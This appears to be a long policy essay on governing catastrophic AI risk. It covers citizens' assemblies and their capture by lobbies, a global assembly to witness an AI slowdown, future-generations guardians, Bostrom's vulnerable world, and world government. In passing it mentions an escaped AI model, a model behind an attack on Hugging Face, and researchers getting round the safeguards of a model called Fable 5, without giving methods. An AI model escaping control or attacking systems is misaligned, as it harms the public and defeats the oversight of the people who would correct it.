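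In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued that elections make capture easy. Candidates need money to win, and voters know too little about most decisions to notice when a politician repays a donor. He would replace the elected legislature with many smaller ones, each dealing with a single subject and made up of 300 people chosen by lot for three-year terms. Lobbies could not gain influence by funding campaigns or cultivating future members, since there would be no campaigns and nobody would know in advance who would be chosen.

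Waxman and McCulloch similarly complain that nobody is elected to high office without rich supporters. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, adds in Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies* that members chosen by lot don't have to think about re-election.

This is a strong argument about campaign money, but lobbies have other ways to influence decisions. Experts on AI lobbying mentioned agenda-setting to Wei and colleagues more often than any other channel, and it doesn't require an election. Members of an assembly begin with little knowledge of the subject, so the people who word the question, write the briefing and pick the speakers have a lot of influence.

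In Condorcet's model, if a slanted briefing raises each of 101 members' probability of voting to weaken a safety rule from 45 to 55 per cent, the probability of a majority for weakening it rises from about 16 to 84 per cent. To achieve this, a company would only need to win over whoever prepared the briefing, rather than bribe 51 members.

Assembly organisers need rules on conflicts of interest, as regulators do, because few people are experts in both assemblies and AI, and some of them have worked with the industry. For example, the political theorist Hélène Landemore sat on the committee that governed a recent French convention and advised an OpenAI programme on public input, according to the biography in her lecture *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* (2025). These ties are public and do not show bias, and she has since criticised OpenAI for doing too little with the programme.

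Some safeguards are fairly easy to adopt. Opposing sides can each choose half the speakers, members can call their own witnesses, and organisers can publish every briefing. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council chooses the topics for new assemblies. Its 24 members have served on earlier assemblies. Lobbyists can still approach them, but they serve on the council for only 18 months.

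### What happened to the recommendations

| Assembly | Members | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, on abortion (2016–17) | 99 and a chair | Five weekends | A referendum in 2018, in which 66 per cent voted to lift the constitutional ban |
| French Citizens' Convention for Climate (2019–20) | 150 | Seven long weekends | 149 proposals, many of which the government weakened or rejected |
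| Global Assembly on climate (2021) | 100 | About ten weeks, online | A declaration that bound nobody |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI (2024) | 60 | Three weekends | Recommendations on European AI policy |

The share of French proposals that became policy depends on how one counts. In March 2021 the news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted about a tenth of them unchanged and rejected roughly half. An interviewer in DemocracyNext's *Politics Without Politicians* says that the vast majority eventually reached legislation "in some form". Both may be right, since weakened proposals count as successes only in the second tally. In February 2021 the assembly's members rated the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

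Macron had offered to put recommendations to a referendum, but the members declined this for most of their proposals. In the DemocracyNext interview, Landemore says she thinks they did not trust their fellow citizens enough, and that a referendum could have made the results close to binding. The Irish assembly's work ended in a referendum, which politicians could not easily ignore. It also helped that Irish voters had to decide one question rather than 149.

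The Global Assembly's organisers chose 100 places in a lottery weighted by population. Local groups listed candidates in each place, and the organisers drew one person from each list, so the local groups had some influence over who could take part. The assembly published an interim statement just before the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow, but its final declaration came out on 18 December 2021, five weeks after the summit ended.

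Assemblies on AI have been small or local. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists a civic assembly in Snohomish and a series of panels in Utah among current American efforts. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent successor to the Global Assembly, supported by Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. The successor planned to begin discussing AI in early 2026. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that the permanent assembly supports, was still working out how to run community assemblies on the subject.

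None of these bodies has had the power to stop a dangerous technology. Their record shows that ordinary people can study a hard subject and agree on detailed proposals, but it doesn't show how they would use real authority over a catastrophic risk, or how hard companies would then try to influence them.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, call for an assembly to help slow the development of frontier AI. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang think none of this will stop the race, because the companies are competing with one another within a larger contest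 between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue that binding rules would let China win, so ending the international race would remove their best excuse for the domestic one.

Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang compare them to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everybody stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only for fear that somebody else will.

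An invented example shows how much trust this takes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of five companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that all four rivals will too. If each rival has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four do is 66 per cent, so the company should race. At 95 per cent each, the chance is 81 per cent and the company should slow down, so a small increase in trust can change every company's decision.

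Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than they need a world government with the power to punish them. Assurance requires a way to verify that each company is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators inside the companies could do the verification, but if the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds, a rival company has little reason to trust the results, and a rival government has even less. The witness Landemore and Tang have in mind is a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

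The argument fails if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 5 in the example, a company would race even if it were certain the others would keep their word, and no witness could change that. A government that expects the first superintelligent AI to give it lasting military superiority may well see the payoffs this way. Landemore and Tang reply that such a lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it, but this is persuasive only to people who already think the danger is high.

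Dividing seats among countries is another difficulty. If seats were allocated by population, about 17 of every 100 members would come from China and about 4 from the United States. American officials would ask whether the Chinese members could safely vote against their own government, and might not accept a body in which Americans held so few seats. Giving China and the United States more seats might win their trust, but would make the assembly less representative of humanity.

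To act as a witness, the assembly would need the evaluators' reports and a right to publish its conclusions, but not the power to shut anything down. Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published the month before, described a "global AI constitution" that a worldwide public process would write. As with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, no court could enforce it, but countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to agreements on chips or computing power. Governments would have to impose those penalties, and would find it hard to use them against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

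An assembly that meets for months cannot approve each new model when a company can build one in 90 days. It could set conditions that apply to every model, such as the reviews a company must finish before it starts the next one. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* describes the slowness of deliberation as a possible benefit, because it delays decisions just long enough to make them legitimate and account for safety. Such a delay is more suitable when deciding whether to allow a dangerous activity than when ordering one to stop.

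### Frazier's constitution council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes a much narrower proposal that would need no agreement with China. AI companies write "constitutions" that set out the values and rules their models should follow. Frazier would have 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions, and the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them.

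Members would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. They would select from texts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would check the candidate texts for gaps and undue risks and study how models trained on them behave, but would not vote. The chosen texts would last for two years, unless CAISI recalled the council because advances in AI had made them outdated.

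A company could ignore the council by giving up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The council is easier to create than Landemore and Tang's assembly because the government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that public input can work for this kind of document. Landemore reports that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, its answers were less biased than the standard model's.

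The council would be quite exposed to capture, though. Experts in government and industry would compile its training materials, and companies would write some of the texts it chose from. Offering three constitutions also lets each company pick the one it finds easiest to follow, so the weakest would set the real minimum. Requiring the same safety rules in all three would fix this while leaving companies a choice on other values.

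The council also could not ensure that a model followed its constitution. Its choice would not apply to models that companies use only internally, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. For existential risk, the council's views on testing and human control would matter more than its views on how a chatbot should talk to users.

### Which tasks suit an assembly?

In a short essay, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. They can also judge afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials should choose the response, within limits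 an assembly helped set beforehand.

The earlier example of three reviewers screening projects illustrates the first task. Experts can calculate that one objection should stop a project if a missed alarm does more than about 127 times as much harm as a false alarm, but they have no special authority to say how much worse a missed alarm is. If an assembly settled on 500 times, engineers could work out which rule to use. Few people can come up with such a number unaided, so it would be better to ask members to choose between concrete cases, such as ten needless shutdowns of a popular model or one missed escape.

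An assembly could recommend equally specific limits on emergency action. Before the suspension of Fable 5, for example, it might have proposed that officials could switch off a model for three days on their own authority, but would have to show their evidence to outside reviewers to keep it off longer. Legislators would still have to put this into law, and they might weaken it first, as happened in France.

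Xiyue would have assemblies both set the limits and review how officials used them. The same people should not do both, since members who wrote a rule may be slow to admit that it was bad. Organisers can easily avoid this by drawing a new group by lottery for each review.

### Secrets and standing assemblies

Xiyue mentions dangerous information as a problem for diagnosis, but reviewers can need much of the same information. To judge whether the commerce secretary was right to suspend Fable 5, they would have to know how Amazon's researchers got round its safeguards. If each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent with 100 reviewers and 11 per cent with 12.

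The assembly could therefore choose a dozen members by lot to see the secret evidence and report to the rest. American grand juries, which have 16 to 23 members, already hear evidence in private. The other members would have to trust the dozen, and the government might refuse clearance to anyone it disliked. Some reviews could wait until the company had fixed the flaw, when publishing the details would do less harm.

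Standing assemblies remove the delay of recruiting and briefing members from scratch. Chwalisz (2024) helped to design the first permanent ones, in Paris and Brussels. The Paris assembly has 100 members who serve for a year, and in 2024 the city council adopted a bill on homelessness that assembly members had helped to write. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a cheaper option, an expert body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI questions. The expert body could, for example, ask a standing climate assembly about AI's effects on the environment.

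A standing assembly could meet within days, which is too slow to direct the first response to an escaped model, but it could decide whether an emergency order should continue. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, long enough for a technical panel to report on the danger and for assembly members who already knew the subject to decide whether that danger justified the shutdown.

Permanence weakens Guerrero's defence against capture, because lobbyists can learn the members' names and have a year or two to befriend them. Some members may also begin to hope for a job in the industry. Shorter terms would help, but a three-month briefing would take up a quarter of a one-year term. A designer could keep a large pool of briefed people and draw the members for each question from it at the last moment. Companies would then have to lobby the whole pool without knowing who would vote.

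### Could AI make assemblies faster?

Landemore thinks a worldwide series of in-person assemblies might take too long, so she proposes three tiers. In the first, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and summarise the answers within months. In the second, people would discuss the resulting draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could accept, amend or replace the earlier text.

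The first tier would use the companies' own chatbots, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month. However, chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity. A survey of a million of them would have almost no random error, but it would still miss the views of people who distrust AI if those people avoid chatbots.

The summaries could be biased too. Landemore cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's and tended to understate how much moral views differ around the world. She also accepts that a few companies would control the models, even if several models checked one another. This is a serious conflict of interest when an assembly is deciding what those companies may do.

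Smaller uses of AI seem safer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a Seoul district where 50 residents drawn by lot discussed climate policy while AI sorted comments from other citizens and showed which views many people shared. The members still did the deliberating. Replacing them with simulated citizens would be a much larger step, which Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

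*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. One test would be to publish the original comments without names and have several independent teams summarise them with different models. If the summaries differed on what people had said, assembly members would need to read a random sample of the comments themselves.

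## Can institutions represent future people?

An assembly chosen by lottery can resemble the living public, but it cannot include people who have not been born. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* points out that future people have an enormous stake in preventing a global catastrophe but no representation today.

How much future people stand to lose from extinction depends partly on whether a person who is never born can lose anything, which some philosophers deny. Even if those philosophers are right, a guardian for future people would have plenty of people to protect. Most victims of a catastrophe fifty years from now would be people who have not been born yet, and they would certainly lose something.

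If proxies cast a vote for each future person, those votes would overwhelm the votes of people alive today, a difficulty that Zwarthoed (2018) raises in *Political Representation of Future Generations*. If a trillion people are yet to be born, the eight billion alive now would hold less than 1 per cent of the votes. Designers therefore need a basis other than population size for deciding how much power to give future interests.

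### Informing, delaying and vetoing

The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose research bodies inside government, "posterity impact statements" for new laws, permanent citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber for future generations. *Institutions for Future Generations*, edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), covers other designs, including an ombudsman.

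| Design | Power | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Research body | To inform | Can shorten detection and deliberation |
| Impact statement | To inform | Delays a new law while officials write the statement |
| Commissioner or ombudsman | To inform, and sometimes to delay | Ranges from no delay to months |
| Reserved seats in parliament | To vote, and in one version to delay | Up to two years |
| Chamber for future generations | To veto | Makes every new law harder to pass |

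Research bodies add the least delay. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 study in which 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. According to an analysis they also cite, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. They would let such bodies choose their own topics, and suggest that professional associations, not politicians, could pick the researchers. Legislators could also be required to read the reports and reply.

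An impact statement would set out a law's effects beyond the next few years. A 2020 bill in Britain's House of Lords would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead or explain why they didn't need to. John and MacAskill want officials to give harm the same weight whenever it occurs. If officials instead discounted deaths by 3 per cent a year merely because they happen later, 1,000 deaths 200 years from now would count as fewer than three deaths today.

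Embarrassment might be enough to enforce the statements. John and MacAskill also suggest a stricter version, in which legislators pay an insurance premium to cover a law's expected damage. That could work for a leaking waste dump, but no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

A bigger problem is that the statements are required only for new laws. A parliament would have to write one to regulate dangerous laboratories, but not to leave them unregulated. Letting a minority of legislators demand a statement on the effects of doing nothing would correct this.

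The proposed chamber has the same weakness on a larger scale. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. The chamber could therefore block a reckless law but not force the other house to accept a safety rule. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts. To keep them focused on the distant future, a body decades later would set their pensions according to how their decisions had turned out.

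The pension scheme works badly for existential risks. Suppose the chamber approves a technology with a 95 per cent chance of making everyone rich and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The members' successors would raise their pensions if the technology made everyone rich, but nobody would be left to cut them if it killed everyone. John and MacAskill call the whole chamber speculative and think it would need a more future-minded culture than any modern nation has.

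Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes reserving about 5 per cent of parliamentary seats for representatives of future people. As Zwarthoed describes the plan, each citizen would cast a second vote to elect these representatives, and a large enough majority of them could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. In a parliament of 200, they would hold ten seats, so if the required majority were two-thirds, seven people could delay a law for two years. In that time, a company that builds a new generation of AI models every 90 days could finish eight generations.

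Dennis Thompson's model for a guardian of future people is the Roman tribunes, who defended the common people. The tribunes could veto laws and force legislators to consider their proposals. For existential risks, the power to force consideration may be more useful than the veto, because the danger often comes from something the law already allows. A guardian who could force a vote on a safety rule within a month would speed up the decision, but legislators would still make it.

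### Three real offices

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed an official guardian for future generations.

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Law passed in March 2001 | 2008 | Law passed in 2015; first commissioner took office in February 2016 |
| Scope | Twelve areas, including technology and health | The environment | Sustainable development and well-being |
| Strongest power | Time to prepare an opinion before a committee debated a bill | Suspending official orders and going to the Constitutional Court | Recommendations that public bodies must follow or justify not following |
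| Budget | A separate line in parliament's budget | Cut heavily when the office lost its independence | About £1.5 million a year, for a staff of about 20 |
| Outcome | Post left empty after one term | Reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 | Still operating |

The law did not give the Israeli office a veto, though many accounts mention one. The law, which the Knesset Commission for Future Generations reprinted in a description of its work, let the commissioner give opinions on bills, write reports and request information from public bodies. Ministers could withhold information that might endanger national security, which would have been a serious limit in a case involving weapons or dangerous pathogens.

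The commissioner's main leverage came from a clause about timing. Committee chairs had to invite him to debates on any bill he considered important for future generations and allow him reasonable time to collect data. If the session ended in one month, a request for two more could stop a bill from passing. The commission's flow chart shows that a bill could also move ahead once the commissioner had agreed changes with the committee. This leverage is probably the "informal veto" that the World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, attributed to the office, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*.

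The commissioner, a judge named Shlomo Shoham, worked on bills about the Mediterranean coast, oversaw the government's water policy and helped design a law on compulsory pensions. The notes to the founding law also mentioned genetic engineering, but existential risk was not a large part of his work.

When the commissioner's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it formally abolished the post in 2010. FDSD, a British group that works on democracy and sustainable development, attributes this to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had not properly separated presenting facts from deciding what was morally good, and so had taken over part of the legislators' job.

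Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers, though only on environmental matters. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, report that the office took on more than 200 substantial cases a year, mostly after public complaints. The commissioner could call for a halt to environmentally damaging activity, with police backing. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, adds that he could suspend administrative orders. He could therefore stop some harmful projects without waiting for parliament to pass a law.

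Hungary's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, wrote a new constitution and merged the country's four ombudsmen into one office. From 2012, the guardian for future generations was a deputy who needed the chief ombudsman's approval to use most of the guardian's old powers. The same constitution expanded the promise to protect forests, farmland and drinking water for future generations, but the guardian now had less power to enforce it.

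Welsh law set well-being duties for 44 public bodies. The Welsh commissioner reviews their progress and makes recommendations, but cannot block decisions. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, objected to a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in June 2019. He cited both its cost and its environmental harm, so it is hard to know how much her objection influenced him. Jones and colleagues saw no sign that the office considered global catastrophic risks in its early years.

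### Do strong guardians last?

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians tend to reject guardians for future people who receive too much power too early. Although a weaker guardian may achieve little, they choose that option for Britain, starting with an informal group of members of parliament from several parties. John and MacAskill likewise think offices with decisive powers are currently too partisan to outlast an election.

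The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Israel's commissioner had little formal power, and Fidesz downgraded all four ombudsmen, not only the one for future generations. Governments have also abolished purely advisory bodies. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and in 2010 the British government abolished its Sustainable Development Commission, which could only advise and criticise.

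Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993. It cannot block anything, but neither could those two bodies, so weakness alone does not explain its survival. All 17 of its members sit in parliament, and they are drawn from every party in proportion to its seats. A government that abolished the committee would therefore take seats from its own side as well as from the opposition. This makeup also means the committee is not very independent of the politicians it advises.

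A weak guardian that lasts a long time can reduce risk more than a strong one that is short-lived. Suppose the annual probability of a final catastrophe is 1 per cent. A strong guardian halves it but lasts only five years, while a weak one cuts it by a tenth and lasts fifty. The chance of surviving fifty years is about 60.5 per cent with no guardian, 62 per cent with the strong one and 63.6 per cent with the weak one. The strong guardian does better only if enough of its work outlasts it, for example because it persuades parliament to pass a law that later governments keep.

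Putting a guardian in the constitution makes abolition harder, but a large enough majority can rewrite the constitution, as happened in Hungary. Public support may protect an office better, though independent officials can struggle to win it. González-Ricoy cites survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, in which putting an independent body in charge of a long-term investment did not noticeably increase support for it. Rules that restricted the government, such as reserving a tax for one purpose, increased support more, since people could see what a rule required but did not know what the officials wanted.

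### Who can speak for the unborn?

People normally choose their representatives, tell them what they want and watch what they do. Zwarthoed notes that future people can do none of these things, so they can never contradict someone who claims to speak for them. An AI developer could say that slowing down would deprive future people of cures, and a safety campaigner could say that speeding up might prevent them from existing. Both may be sincere, but they may also have something to gain from making these claims.

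González-Ricoy cites Anja Karnein's warning that officials could use the supposed interests of future generations as an excuse for neglecting people alive now. Reserved seats are open to the same abuse. Ekeli expects ordinary parties to set up fake "future" parties to win extra seats, and would ban this, but judges would then have to decide who really cares about future generations.

One reply is that a guardian can act as a trustee, someone who uses their own judgement about another person's interests, as a doctor does for an unconscious patient. People in 2300 will need clean water and adequate food, even though nobody knows what music they will like. This reply is strongest for existential risks, since on almost any plausible view of what future people want, they would not prefer a ruined or permanently enslaved world. It helps much less with questions like how much public debt to leave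 them.

Zwarthoed also suggests choosing guardians more carefully, as people do with judges and nannies, instead of relying on punishing them later. The Israeli commissioner had to have stayed out of party politics for two years, and the Hungarian one had to be an expert in environmental law. These rules exclude some obvious conflicts of interest. But González-Ricoy points out that expertise does not reveal a person's goals, and that central bankers and judges seem no less partisan than other citizens.

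A narrow mandate would make false claims easier to spot. "Prevent extinction and permanent tyranny" gives an official far less room to make them than "protect future generations". Fodor (2013) found in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers* that four such offices never precisely defined the second phrase. Close supervision by elected politicians would also help, but it would bring back the short-term pressure that the guardian was meant to escape.

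A guardian who can only speak or delay also does less damage if the guardian's claim is false. *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?* (Beckman and Uggla, 2017) favours an ombudsman who cannot compel anyone, partly because this fits better with democratic legitimacy. Legislators could reject the ombudsman's claim after hearing the evidence. Limiting any delay to a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and requiring published reasons would have given Israeli legislators fewer grounds for complaint.

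Karsten Klint Jensen objects that living people will choose bad guardians if they do not care about the future, and will not need guardians if they do. This is called the "Münchhausen problem", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. But people who care about the future may still need guardians, because people can neglect things they care about. Some savers lock their money away until they retire for this reason. Ekeli's second vote would similarly make citizens think about the future separately from their own taxes.

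In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), Ludvig Beckman disputes the claim that democratic decisions are legitimate only if they include future generations. Zwarthoed cites Beckman's earlier argument that today's laws do not bind future people, because future people can change those laws. This is a good argument about tax laws, but it does not apply to extinction, which cannot be reversed.

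Even if Beckman is right about democracy, one can still argue for a guardian on grounds of justice, as a means of preventing serious harm to future people. On this argument, future people have no claim to a share of power for its own sake, and an adviser is enough if the advice prevents the harm. The argument also gives no reason to keep a guardian who achieves nothing.

### The UN declaration of 2024

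In February 2024, Day's *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System* reported that the UN Secretary-General planned to appoint an envoy for future generations. That September, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. They took note of the plan for an envoy, promised to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and agreed to review their progress at a meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

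The declaration binds no government and gives nobody the power to delay or veto a decision. An envoy could still draw attention to neglected risks, but as Day points out, each country would rather let others pay for a global public good.

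## Would a world authority be safer than many separate ones?

A world authority could make every country help prevent a catastrophe, which a declaration cannot do. The case for creating one is that a single country, or even a single person, may one day be able to destroy civilisation. But if the authority itself became the danger, no other government would be left to stop it.

### The vulnerable world argument

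Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can undo an invention. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

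According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes enough in these respects:

- Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
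- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Many such disasters would not be existential. He describes four ways a technology could cause devastation.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
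|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A first strike that destroys all the enemy's missiles | Global governance |
| Many small harms add up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | Global governance |
| An experiment has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone who could run it |

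Narrower remedies often fail against the first danger. Governments cannot restrict materials that are already everywhere, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80.

Bostrom concludes that states would have to watch almost everyone in real time, for instance with the wearable cameras and microphones that worry Cremer and Kemp. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. Some countries would refuse to install it, so somebody would also need the power to compel them.

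He doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning. A laboratory might publish a result, and the following week a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. They could build one early and leave it mostly switched off, but a future tyrant would only have to switch it on.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and offers it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other reasons that he mostly leaves aside. It supports only the powers to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. Limiting the powers to those uses would be hard, because cameras that can recognise bombs can also be used to monitor protests. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties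 give permission. This would make abuse harder, but the parties would have to answer within minutes if someone was assembling a bomb.

### A tyranny without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), argues that a world government could itself become a catastrophe. He studies totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

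Caplan thinks the outside world did much to change those successors' minds. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent such doubts by cutting off foreign contact, but then it falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no neighbours. It could stagnate for centuries without losing a war, and its officials would have no better society to compare it with.

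People would also be unable to "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, an objection that the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* raises against any world government, not only a totalitarian one. Bostrom himself concedes that if a special interest or a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way.

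Like other dictators, the rulers of a world tyranny might hear bad news late or ignore it, as Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Caplan adds that totalitarian states can respond forcefully to dangers they take seriously.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's system does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it decayed, no free countries would be left to act as a safety valve. On the other side, Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, points out that anarchy has risks too.

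Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

Whether that is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the world is without such an authority. Ord estimated existential risk at about 1 in 6 over the next century. Suppose every century were that dangerous and a world authority halved the risk. Using Caplan's guesses, the chance of avoiding both a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny for ten centuries would be about 16 per cent with many countries and 31 per cent with a world authority. If the risk were only 1 in 100 per century, the figures would be 90 and 71 per cent. On these assumptions, the authority would be safer only if the risk without it exceeded about 5.5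 per cent per century.

These figures depend on guesses, including the generous one that a world authority would halve the risk. But they help explain why people who agree about the danger of tyranny can still disagree about world government.

### How fast do international bodies decide?

Existing international bodies are much weaker than the authority Bostrom describes, but their record shows how quickly governments can decide together and what happens when one of them objects.

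| Event | Starting point | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of South Korea | Invasion, 25 June 1950 | Security Council condemned it, 25 June | Same day |
| Ebola in West Africa | Guinea's report, 23 March 2014 | WHO declared an emergency, 8 August | 138 days |
| COVID-19 | First reports reached the WHO, 31 December 2019 | WHO declared an emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Ceasefire during the pandemic | UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 March 2020 | Security Council backed it, 1 July | 100 days |
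| Invasion of Ukraine | Invasion, 24 February 2022 | Russia vetoed a resolution, 25 February | No decision |

The UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen members to agree, and any of the five permanent members can veto a decision on substance. When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, the council acted within a day because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. It met just as quickly when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Russia vetoed the resolution condemning the invasion. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, which may embarrass the country responsible but does not overrule it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have vetoes, so either could block council action against itself.

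No government can veto an emergency declaration by the World Health Organization (WHO). Its director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and then decides alone. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members were against it. But governments can still cause delay, because the WHO relies on them for information and access. In June 2014 its officials discussed declaring an emergency over Ebola and worried that it would anger the affected countries or damage their economies. By the time the WHO declared one in August, more than 900 people had died.

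The WHO's expert committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. It recommended the declaration a week later, and most governments then did little until March. Such a declaration does not oblige governments to close borders or buy masks, so making it a week earlier might have changed very little.

Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that are spreading widely or are likely to. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The new level may make the seriousness of an outbreak clearer, but it does not make the first alarm come sooner. Countries still have 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and another 24 to report it. The changes also gave the WHO no power to punish a country that reports late. The United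 States rejected them in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform" that would give him standing authority to bring governments, UN agencies, companies and others together as soon as a major global shock began, without waiting for a vote. The platform would have been temporary and would have given him no power over any country. Some governments objected that it might intrude on their sovereignty or duplicate existing bodies. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within its existing authority. Governments that withheld this limited power are unlikely to let a world authority shut down their laboratories.

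### One AI project or several?

Governments could create a narrower world authority by putting the most advanced AI research into one joint project and forbidding anyone else to build comparable systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a body of this kind in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.)

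A joint AI project would have no rivals, so it could pause for a year without falling behind. Evaluators could examine all the most dangerous work in one place, and security staff would have only one set of model weights to protect. With several projects, a thief only needs to find one with poor security, and the least careful developer can cause a disaster for everyone.

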